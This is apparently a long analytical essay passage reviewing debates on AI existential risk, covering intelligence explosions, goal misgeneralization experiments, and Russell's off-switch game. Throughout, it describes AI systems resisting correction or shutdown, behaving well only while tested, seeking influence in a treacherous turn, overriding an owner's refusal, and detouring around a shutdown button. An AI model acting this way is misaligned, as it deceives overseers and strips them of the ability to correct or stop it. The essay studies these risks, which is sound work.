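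Nobody in the thread considered that machines might acquire evolved drives from humans. If Russell is right that language models pick up human ambitions from the text they imitate, LeCun and Zador's claim that machines did not undergo natural selection is true but less reassuring than it was in 2019.

### Brakes, bridges and Facebook

Pinker likes to turn Russell's own remark against him, that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because that is what building bridges means. Pinker thinks the same is true of AI, which engineers develop gradually, test and keep adjusting. They give a car brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, and he sees no reason why they would give a far more powerful machine just one goal. LeCun agreed that a car without brakes would be deadly, and asked, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

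Russell has a good answer to the objection about a single goal. However many goals designers include, the machine has to combine them into a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking can still leave something out. Lists of human values don't mention the colour of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be very upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Russell invited Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper.

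In LeCun's version, the list can be incomplete as long as there is a way to add to it. Parents correct children, and laws correct companies and governments, which he counts as superhuman entities. He thinks machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. About two years before the exchange, it had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

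Russell replied that this supported his argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used, something LeCun had said only a stupid person would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed course.

Both of them read the example correctly. It refutes the claim that competent people wouldn't deploy a bad objective, and it supports the claim that they can replace one. LeCun then suggested the two might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective nobody could change.

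LeCun's examples of successful correction all come from systems that were too weak to prevent it or didn't try. Facebook's software, for instance, had no plan to stop its engineers from editing it. Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to stop its engineers from changing its objective, since with a new objective it might not fetch the coffee.

Companies are the exception, because some of them resist correction. LeCun had said that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell answered with the counterexample of climate change, which nobody designed. He argued that fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone else. Pinker's simpler explanation is that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. This resembles Wiblin's reply to Christian and seems at least as good as Russell's explanation, but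 it still describes a bad objective that people failed to fix.

Russell is also sceptical about testing. Intel ran billions of calculations on its Pentium chip and still sold it with a division fault that made some answers wrong. (Russell remembered it as a multiplication fault.) Testing a very capable machine would be harder, because what matters is how the world changes once the machine acts on it.

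Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee how a machine will fail, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee how people will react, and that the machine can learn about the world only as fast as experiments allow. This is a good argument against the possibility of a machine that never makes mistakes, but a weaker one against a machine that makes fewer mistakes than its opponents.

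If the safeguards failed, LeCun would build a second machine solely to stop the first. He claimed that with similar computing power the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio worried that this guard would carry weapons and might have a bad objective too. LeCun compared it to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Stopping one machine is certainly easier to specify as an objective than everything people care about, but the guard would still have to recognise when to act and obey when told to stop.

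Bengio came closest to explaining why LeCun and Russell weighed the same facts so differently. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned objectives, whereas Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. He also pointed out that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

Russell is less gloomy than this debate can make him sound. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either restrict the technology or learn to make it safe. He expects engineers to deal with the problem partly because people are drawing attention to it. He sees drawing attention to risks as what a culture of safety consists of, and compares it to a nuclear engineer pointing out how a reactor could melt down without opposing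 electricity.

### Present harms

Even a critic who accepted everything so far could say that this is the wrong risk to worry about now. Marcus and Davis compared it to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done people more good. The investor Matt Turck, in *AI’s Trust Problem*, calls this one of his favourite passages in *Rebooting AI*. Robots were struggling with doorknobs, and Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. Prometheus Root's summary of the book, also titled *Rebooting AI*, quotes Marcus and Davis's greatest fear, that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp".

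Etzioni wanted people to work on the competing problems of how AI affects jobs and whether software for criminal sentencing and credit scoring discriminates. The LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces his 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article in full and answers it paragraph by paragraph. Pinker spoke of a limited "worry budget", which he would rather use on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He also objected to reasoning in which a tiny chance of losing the whole human future could justify any expense, even on preventing the evolution of toxic killer gerbils.

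Russell asked whether Pinker would feel the same if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. The gerbil comparison fails because, if AI is a danger, it is one that people are investing heavily in creating. Russell also compared AI to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on the problem, since nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

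Etzioni named some warning signs, or "canaries", for when to start designing off-switches and deciding what AI must never do. They included programs that frame their own learning problems, self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and an assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He wrote that there would be "ample time" for this work after one of them arrived. His critic on LessWrong objected that, by Etzioni's own account, the signs show that the field has reached a turning point, which is late to begin a job of unknown length. The critic compared this to waiting for a local epidemic before funding the agencies that prepare for pandemics.

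These replies address the claim that it is too early to start, but not the claim that fear of the distant future takes attention away from people whom software is harming now. Neither side produced evidence on whether it does, though Christian's book is some evidence that it needn't, since he makes COMPAS and the boat race part of the same story. Even if the critics are right about attention, their argument is about priorities and doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

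Leslie praised Russell's account of how people misuse AI today, but wrote that the real control problem is reining in AI's "triumphalist creators". Russell's three principles don't fully address this objection, because they are about how to design a machine and can't make a company adopt the design. Bengio raised a similar worry in the 2019 thread, that someone greedy for power could deliberately release a dangerous system, even one that wasn't superintelligent.

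### Where the critics stand now

Bengio's view has changed the most. In 2019 he thought it was unclear whether people could solve the problem of misaligned objectives, but reasonable to expect that they would. He liked Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about their goals, and he agreed with LeCun that none of this resembled *The Terminator*. In a 2023 debate, he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI might threaten human existence, while LeCun and Mitchell argued that it didn't. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, recalled Mitchell dismissing the concern as ungrounded speculation because people had exaggerated earlier fears.

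Mitchell had already said something similar in *Quanta* in December 2022, remarking that to many outsiders AI alignment "looks something like a religion", with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine (quoted in Mind Matters 2022). This is hard to deny of some online forums, but it does not refute Russell's arguments.

Marcus still doubts that language models are reliable, but his doubts have made him more worried about how companies use them. In March 2023 he, Russell and Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of the warning signs that Etzioni called canaries has also appeared since he wrote, because chatbots now hold substantive conversations on rich topics every day.

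LeCun's views have changed less. In August 2025 he proposed building guardrails into AI systems, above all submission to humans and empathy. This repeats his 2019 advice about safeguards but names two of them, and Russell's earlier question about what such a list leaves out still applies.

At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them dangerously by giving them drives and desires, according to an article quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He had founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build systems of roughly this kind. His proposal accepts Russell's point about the coffee robot but goes further, since Russell's machines would still have a goal. It would also mean giving up, or building separately, the programs many customers want most,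 which carry out tasks for people.

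## Does the argument work without an intelligence explosion?

In Bostrom's 2014 argument, the intelligence explosion gives one system an unbeatable lead and leaves nobody time to correct a bad objective. Without an explosion, a bad objective may be no worse than the greenhouse program's, which the grower notices and fixes. If the newer books rely less on the explosion, they need another reason why people couldn't notice and fix a bad objective in a far more capable machine.

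### What each book says about self-improvement

Russell discusses Good's idea for about two pages in *Human Compatible*. He finds it plausible, and compares an intelligence explosion to a chemical one, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other. He adds that a machine with almost any objective would have a reason to improve itself, so it probably would if it could. But he concedes that improvements may get harder as a machine becomes more intelligent, and that he sees no obvious way to prove an explosion must occur.

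How fast ability grows depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose each version of a machine is 10% more capable than the one before, and the first takes 12 months to design. If every later version takes 20% less time than the last, an unlimited number of versions would arrive within five years. The first ten would take about four and a half years and multiply ability by 2.6, and all the rest would come in the remaining six and a half months. In practice, the machine would run short of chips and electricity. If every version instead takes 12 months, ability grows by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years.

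Russell argues that if a superhuman machine reached a limit in improving itself, people would reach theirs even sooner and could not create superintelligence either. This argument does not cover the case in which improvement continues at an ordinary pace. Machines could then overtake people without an intelligence explosion, and the argument about objectives would have to hold without one.

Russell thinks that if an explosion came before people could control even slightly superhuman machines, it would be too late to gain control, but he doesn't make the danger depend on one. According to the review of his book on the blog Slate Star Codex, he mentions the far-out scenarios without dwelling on them. He prefers to discuss the King Midas problem, because solving it would also solve the gorilla problem. If machines have the same objectives as people, they won't come into conflict with people,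 however capable they become.

In one of Russell's scenarios, people lose control slowly, to a machine that doesn't have to redesign itself. He expects people to give machines objectives such as profit, engagement, good scores on happiness surveys or lower energy use, rather than tell them to take over the world. A machine can change what people do by changing their circumstances, for example by paying or threatening them, or by changing what they want and expect. The second way is easier for a machine that chooses what people read and watch for hours every day. A machine that had to reduce energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children, and there might be no particular day on which anyone noticed that it was in charge.

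Russell did expect a different kind of jump. He told the writer Martin Ford, in *Stuart J. Russell*, that once an AGI can read beyond kindergarten level, "it will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". Language models have since been trained on more text than any person could read, but they improved over several generations. Ord suggested in 2024 that models trained on human text might level off near human ability.

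In the pages reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord mentions self-improvement twice. One mention is in his list of ways an AI could gain power over everyone, where it uses stolen computers to make itself more intelligent. The AI could instead run billions of cooperating copies of itself, invent weapons, blackmail world leaders, or get its human followers to use weapons of mass destruction. Copying matters most here, because a program that can spend money directly on more copies of itself can gain power without becoming more intelligent.

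Ord's other mention of an intelligence explosion is in a list of reasons why progress might be sudden, along with unpredictable research breakthroughs and running the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware.

An intelligence explosion plays little part in Christian's book, which is mostly about systems that already exist. A review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reads him as arguing that people are not ready to entrust their fates to models, even if models are improving. This claim could be true even if AI never got better at designing AI.

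### What has to take the explosion's place

Without an explosion, the argument requires that machines eventually become better than people at the skills that decide a conflict, even if this takes decades, and that they be widely used. A system that improved itself very quickly could gain its lead inside one laboratory, but one that improves slowly gets most of its influence from the people who let it run things. Russell notes that the programs that choose social media posts are not particularly intelligent, yet they affect the whole world because they reach billions of people. Wide use can also make systems harder to correct. Christian told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's power to cut off GPT-3's users would stop being a safeguard if somebody could build an equally good model on a laptop with $100 worth of electricity.

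Without an intelligence explosion, the argument works only if the machines also hide their faults or resist correction, since people would otherwise have many chances to find a bad objective. Suppose people check ten successive versions of a system, with a 30% chance each time of finding the fault. If the checks are independent, the chance of missing it every time is only about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that the system recognises the checks and behaves well during them, the chance of missing the fault rises to about 22%, and ten more checks of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

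For the argument to work, people also have to keep using the systems despite the warning signs, perhaps because they fear a rival will go ahead. Wiblin described a milder version to Christian, in which safety research goes well but too slowly because companies move researchers to products that sell sooner. Companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

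The newer argument therefore replaces one speculative premise with several more ordinary ones. They are easier to check, but all of them have to be true for the argument to work.

### How long a repair takes

Ord writes that humanity's survival may depend on learning to align and control AI faster than people make it dangerous. Suppose it takes six months to notice a bad objective, find the cause and replace the system.

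| Ability doubles every | Doublings during the repair | Ability after six months, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 0.07 | 1.05 times |
| One year | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Four months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |

The number of times capability doubles during a repair is the repair time divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every seven years, the steady 10% a year from the earlier example, the newest machines are only slightly more capable when the repair is ready than when engineers found the fault. If it doubles every four months, they are nearly three times as capable by then, and they may have the same fault. To keep growth during the repair down to 5% at that rate, the engineers would have to finish in about nine days.

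Four months is close to some recent estimates for one kind of ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. A system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at resisting its makers. The table shows how the two speeds interact, but it doesn't predict when people would lose control.

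An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, where the doubling time shrinks towards zero and no repair is fast enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that by default there would be no time for slow trial and error, and suggests setting up some institutions beforehand. But the ratio of repair time to doubling time can also become dangerous because repairs take too long. In Christian's pneumonia story, Caruana took about twenty years to find the program's other dangerous rules, even though the program wasn't hiding anything.

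Growth during the repair matters much less if people stop using the system and stop building stronger ones until they understand the fault. The grower can easily do this with her greenhouse, but it will be harder for a company whose customers depend on its system and whose rivals don't stop.

### The case for trial and error

Russell gives the example of designing a self-driving car by trial and error. If somebody tells the car to reach the airport as fast as possible, it will drive at 180 miles an hour. If they add the speed limit, it will swerve through traffic and brake as hard as it can. Eventually they add enough considerations for it to drive roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Simulators and test drivers catch many of the mistakes, and the rest show up on the road. Russell says this can't work for superintelligent systems with a global impact, because there are "no simulators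 and no do-overs".

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether people would face such a system without earlier practice. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he mainly criticised Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought both men pictured a single system that quickly goes from unimpressive to overwhelming. If ability instead grows gradually across many systems, people should meet milder versions of the same faults first, while the damage is small. People would also have ordinary reasons to fix these faults, since few customers want a product that does the wrong thing.

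Garfinkel also doubted that developers would create a very capable system first and discover its objective afterwards, because the same training process shapes both. A household robot that learned only to remove dust might rip open the cushions to get at more of it, and its makers would change the training long before the robot was able to run a city. His argument resembles Mitchell's view that goals and intelligence develop together, but it relies on how engineers work rather than on her stronger claim about what general intelligence must include.

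The dispute returned with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the people most associated with the idea of an intelligence explosion. The reviewer Clara Collier was baffled that they hadn't explained why they expected one, since she thought everything else depended on it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post defending the book, agrees that MIRI had long talked about rapid self-improvement but denies that the core argument needs it.

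The review in Lawfare finds the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system. Garfinkel had pointed out much the same gap. If there are years of increasingly capable systems, people may learn from them how to make the next ones safe. *IABIED Book Review* argues that it is too optimistic to expect engineers to make AI safe step by step, as they did with cars and electricity. A car's brakes work much the same in a test as on the road, but an AI system that recognises tests might behave differently during them.

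### Christiano's two slow failures

Seven months before *Human Compatible* came out, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, described how gradual progress could still end badly. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he said catastrophe probably wouldn't come from one malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly takes over.

In the first part of the essay, people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. It is easier to train a program to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. At first, people notice when a measure differs from what they want, and they change it. As programs like these run more of the economy and get better at influencing the measures and the people who set them, the measures become harder to correct. Companies report profits and people say in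 surveys that they are satisfied, but they understand less and less of what is happening and gradually lose the ability to change it.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the failure Christiano describes is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of its objections is decisive. It reads Christiano as saying that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. That step seems the most open to doubt. Christiano's backflip experiment narrowed the gap, but the same method also rewarded a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, so the experiments support both sides.

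The second part of the essay is closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn, though no single system is in the lead. Training keeps programs that do well on tests. Some may do well because they seek influence and have worked out that passing tests is a way to get it. People then give these programs jobs throughout the economy, where they behave well as long as they would lose more than they gained by misbehaving. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could change that. If some programs stopped cooperating during the crisis, others might gain by doing the same, and the failures could spread faster than people could contain them.

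The argument doesn't need a program that improves itself. Its weak point is the claim that training will produce influence-seekers and that people will fail to spot them, which Christiano argues is plausible but doesn't demonstrate. Garfinkel is right that gradual progress gives people warnings, but they still have to recognise the warnings and be willing to act on them. Neither Russell nor Ord can show that they won't. Without an intelligence explosion, the argument therefore still gives reasons to think that a catastrophe could happen, but fewer reasons to treat one as the default outcome.

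### AI that speeds up AI research

By 2026, AI companies were reporting on self-improvement in their own laboratories. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes a loop that begins when a machine becomes better than people at designing AI. The companies describe a less dramatic process, in which better tools help human researchers work faster and the researchers use the time saved to improve the tools.

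Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

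All of these claims come from companies that sell the systems, and the independent evidence is more mixed. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two case studies are a small test, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging it. OpenAI's system has a similar limit. Help Net Security (2026) reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

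Faster coding also speeds up research overall by less than the percentages suggest. If half of a project's time goes into writing code, and AI does that part ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software generally, with AI increasing coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Test results also show no obvious recent jump. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in September 2026 that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. This year's automation may not have affected the index yet.

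In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers what would happen if machines designed their successors. He imagines a robot, Robbie Mark I, whose only objective is to satisfy the preferences of its owner, Harriet. It should build its knowledge of those preferences, and its uncertainty about them, into Robbie Mark II, because that would serve Harriet best. So an intelligence explosion might be safe if the first machine had the right objective.

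But Mark I can't fully predict a machine more capable than itself, and researchers have no clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo seems to have the purpose of winning, but when it calculates that its opponent can win whatever it does, it plays more or less at random instead of setting a trap. If researchers can't say exactly what purpose AlphaGo has, they will struggle to prove that a machine has passed on the right one. A machine with a bad objective would also have reason to pass on that objective, as Ord warned about scheming models in 2026.

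If AI cut the time needed for new advances to 55% of its former length, a four-month doubling time would fall to 2.2 months, and a six-month repair would span 2.7 doublings instead of 1.5. If AI cut the repair time to 55% as well, the repair would again span 1.5. Faster AI research therefore makes a bad objective harder to correct only if it speeds up the building of new systems more than the checking of existing ones. It may well do so, because checking depends heavily on judgement, and people still supplied most of the judgement in both Kirgis's tests and OpenAI's tasks.

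## Would a better objective be enough?

If a wrong objective makes a capable machine dangerous, and engineers may have little time to replace it, they have good reason to get the objective right before training starts. Researchers who worry about AI at least as much as Russell does have raised two doubts about whether that would be enough. First, a system may not end up pursuing the objective it was trained on, even if that objective is perfect. Second, the machine Russell proposes, which starts out unsure of what people want, may stop letting them correct it once it has learned enough, or wrongly concluded that it has.

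### The goal a system learns

In June 2019, four months before *Human Compatible* came out, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They start from the fact that a training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a neural network for ones that score well. The network it produces usually isn't an optimizer. For example, training can make a network good at labelling photographs, but the network doesn't weigh up plans for getting more photographs labelled.

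Training might, however, produce a network that does search through options for the one that best serves some goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure the base optimizer. Engineers write the base optimizer's objective, which is the kind that goes wrong in the story of King Midas. The mesa-optimizer acquires its own objective during training, because pursuing that objective scored well. Hubinger and colleagues use the term inner alignment for the problem of getting this objective to match the engineers' objective.

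A system can learn a different objective from the one in its reward function, because training corrects it only when it loses points. Suppose the greenhouse grower finally writes a flawless reward function, which covers ripe tomatoes, the well, the stream and her pickers, and trains a picking program for one season on a red variety. A program that learned to pick ripe tomatoes would score the same as one that learned to pick red things. If she plants a yellow variety the next year, the first program will still pick the ripe tomatoes, but the second will leave them to rot and strip the red peppers in the next bay, even though her reward function was correct.

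This is goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, 10 of them, so the reward function exactly matches what the researchers wanted.

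In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing one route. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

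This failure is different from reward hacking, in which an agent such as OpenAI's boat earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The CoinRun agent scored low because it was skilfully doing something that no longer earned reward.

Two further tests showed that two parts of the agent had learned different wrong goals. One part chooses moves, and the other estimates how many points are still to come. The estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was in view. When Langosco and colleagues let the character walk through the end wall, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the character carried on through it all 114 times it got that far.

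In another game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned points. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it got stuck trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

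Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. They compare how well its path can be explained by pursuit of a goal and by fixed habits. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of goal-seeking above 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and about 7% for an agent that had memorized a path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. "Goal-seeking" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so CoinRun supports only part of what Hubinger and colleagues feared.

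### How easy is it to fix?

In CoinRun, the agent became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In those levels, running right and getting the coin were no longer the same thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed only in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

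*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. The paper reports that the agent learned the right goal.

These results are good evidence against the idea that training produces goals at random. But all the repairs needed levels in which the coin had moved, and the researchers knew to supply those levels because they had created the misleading pattern themselves. An engineer training a general assistant doesn't know which of thousands of coincidences in its training the assistant has relied on. Some situations are also hard to include in training at all. If the difference between the intended goal and the learned one appears only when a system could really escape human control, nobody can safely make such situations 2% of its training.

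### Does a trained system want reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A greenhouse program of this kind would choose to earn points without growing tomatoes rather than grow tomatoes without earning points. He doesn't expect training to produce reward optimizers.

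His reason is how the training works. Suppose a program picks a certain watering schedule half the time, and one day the schedule earns more points than usual. The training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that it picks the schedule slightly more often in similar conditions, perhaps 52% of the time. The procedure uses the points to make this adjustment, but the program doesn't have to perceive them or plan for them. The program comes to pursue goals that depend on what it was responding to when the points arrived, which may be the soil, the time of day or the colour red.

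Turner's view bears on Ord's 2020 argument that a machine trained on reward would resist being switched off. If Turner is right, a reward function shapes a system's behaviour, but the trained system needn't care about the reward. That would remove one reason to expect machines to seize control of their own reward signal. A flawed reward function might also produce a decent system, as a parent's clumsy praise can help produce a decent child. But the outcome would be harder to predict, because engineers can read a reward function but can't yet determine what a system has learned from it.

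Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the method Langosco and colleagues used on CoinRun. In these methods, the agent doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. A system that does, and that has information about how its makers grade it, could aim for a high grade. Ord's 2025 examples of models whose reasoning dwells on grading count against a broad version of Turner's claim, though a model might pursue a high grade only as a means to something else.

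### Yudkowsky and Soares on what training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws a much darker conclusion from the gap between training and goals. The book describes modern AI as grown more than built, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers but not what the adjusted numbers do. Its main comparison is with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who left more descendants. A taste for sweet food helped those ancestors because sugar supplies energy. But people came to like the sweetness itself, and once they were clever enough they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from knowing only that evolution selects for reproduction.

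They infer that a superintelligent machine would want things related to its training in ways nobody could foresee. The world that best satisfied those wants would almost certainly have no place for people, and people could not prevent it. They conclude that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods will kill everyone, and they want governments to stop the work everywhere.

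Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison, noting that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. It illustrates well how selection for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it has obvious weaknesses as a forecast. Evolution couldn't inspect its products, foresee anything or deliberately change the training, and engineers can do all of these to some extent. Billions of people also still want children, so human desires aren't completely unrelated to what evolution selected for.

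The experiments give Yudkowsky and Soares only partial support. They show that a learned goal can differ from the intended one even when the reward function is perfect, but not that it will be wildly different. "Go right" is a simple goal, close to the intended one and easy to guess. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that closeness in training is little reassurance once a system has vastly more options, as Bostrom argued with his example of an AI that uses electrodes to maximize its sponsor's happiness. That is a serious reply, but it depends mostly on how capable the machine becomes, which CoinRun can't test.

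None of the three books made this problem central, although Hubinger's group had described it before any of them appeared. Russell came near it when he doubted that researchers can say exactly what purpose AlphaGo has. Christian came closest, describing simulated creatures that starved because they had learned to like being near trees. Ord added the problem to his argument only in 2025.

### Getting Russell's objective into a machine

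If training can fail to instil a goal as simple as reaching a coin, it can presumably fail to instil "satisfy human preferences". Yudkowsky pressed this point against Russell, whose Berkeley centre is called CHAI, in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports at length. He objected that nobody knows how to tell a modern system to pursue any particular thing in the world, whether paperclips or its owner's hidden preferences.

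Russell replied that this applies only to systems made entirely by deep learning. AlphaZero, for example, also contains an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future AI might combine neural networks with parts that people program. Yudkowsky accepted that this works for board games, where the programmers know the whole environment and can say exactly what counts as winning. But he said that while a program that watches the world through a webcam can be aimed at producing a certain webcam image, nobody knows how to aim it at the actual paperclips in front of the lens.

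Each of them has a point, but the last few years have supported Yudkowsky's view more, since the leading systems are still overwhelmingly built with deep learning.

### A machine that is nearly sure

Suppose somebody builds the machine Russell describes. In the off-switch game, it defers to a person because she may know something it doesn't, but that reason weakens as the machine learns. In the example from Russell's group, the action was worth either +50 or −50 to her, and the robot started 60% sure that it was good. If the robot later becomes 99% sure, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49. Deferring to someone who errs with probability *e* is worth 49.5(1 − *e*) − 0.5*e*, or 49.5 − 50*e*, so it is better only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

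| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 10% |
| 99% | 49 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 49.9 | 49.95 | 0.1% |

Even a perfect judge adds only half a point at 99%, and few people are right 99 times in 100 about anything complicated.

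The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) found the same fragility in Russell's hotel example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Neth supposes that the robot thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. The robot does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, either because the robot mishears her or because she is fooling herself.

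The robot may also take Alice's answer into account and still override it. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" from Alice makes it about 84% likely that she doesn't want the room. But booking is worth an average of −5 to her if she doesn't want it and +45 if she does. The average value of booking is therefore still about +2.8, so the robot books the room she has just refused. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened deferring to gathering free information. Neth's example shows that the two differ, since a robot can value what it learns from Alice and still not let her decide.

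Neth adds that the proof assumes a robot that maximizes average value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to avoid information, because the information might mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly also requires, in general, more computation than any real machine can do.

None of this shows that a deferential robot is impossible. Even a robot that is 99% sure it is right will defer to a fairly unreliable person if it thinks being wrong might be terrible. Neth's best point is that the robot's behaviour then depends on the beliefs its designers gave it. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but they now have to write down the correct starting beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard.

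### Carey's faulty button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out what happens when designers make a mistake in Russell's set-up. A machine chooses between a safe action, always worth 1 to a person, and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about her preferences that only she knows. The machine starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Carey then supposes that one machine in ten has a programming mistake, a plus sign where there should be a minus, which makes it calculate that the gamble is worth 2 or 54.

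The faulty machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as Russell recommends, and it takes what she says into account. This makes no difference, because the gamble looks better than the safe action in both of the cases it considers possible. If she orders it to shut down, which is worth 0, it still values the gamble at 2 or more, so it carries on. In 5% of cases she loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive average.

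If the designers instead hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, its operator can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts on the gamble. She then gets 1 from the nine good machines and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid the place where the button works, because it will take a detour if it can. Carey tries giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing. That works if the detour lowers its reward even slightly, and fails if the detour raises it a little.

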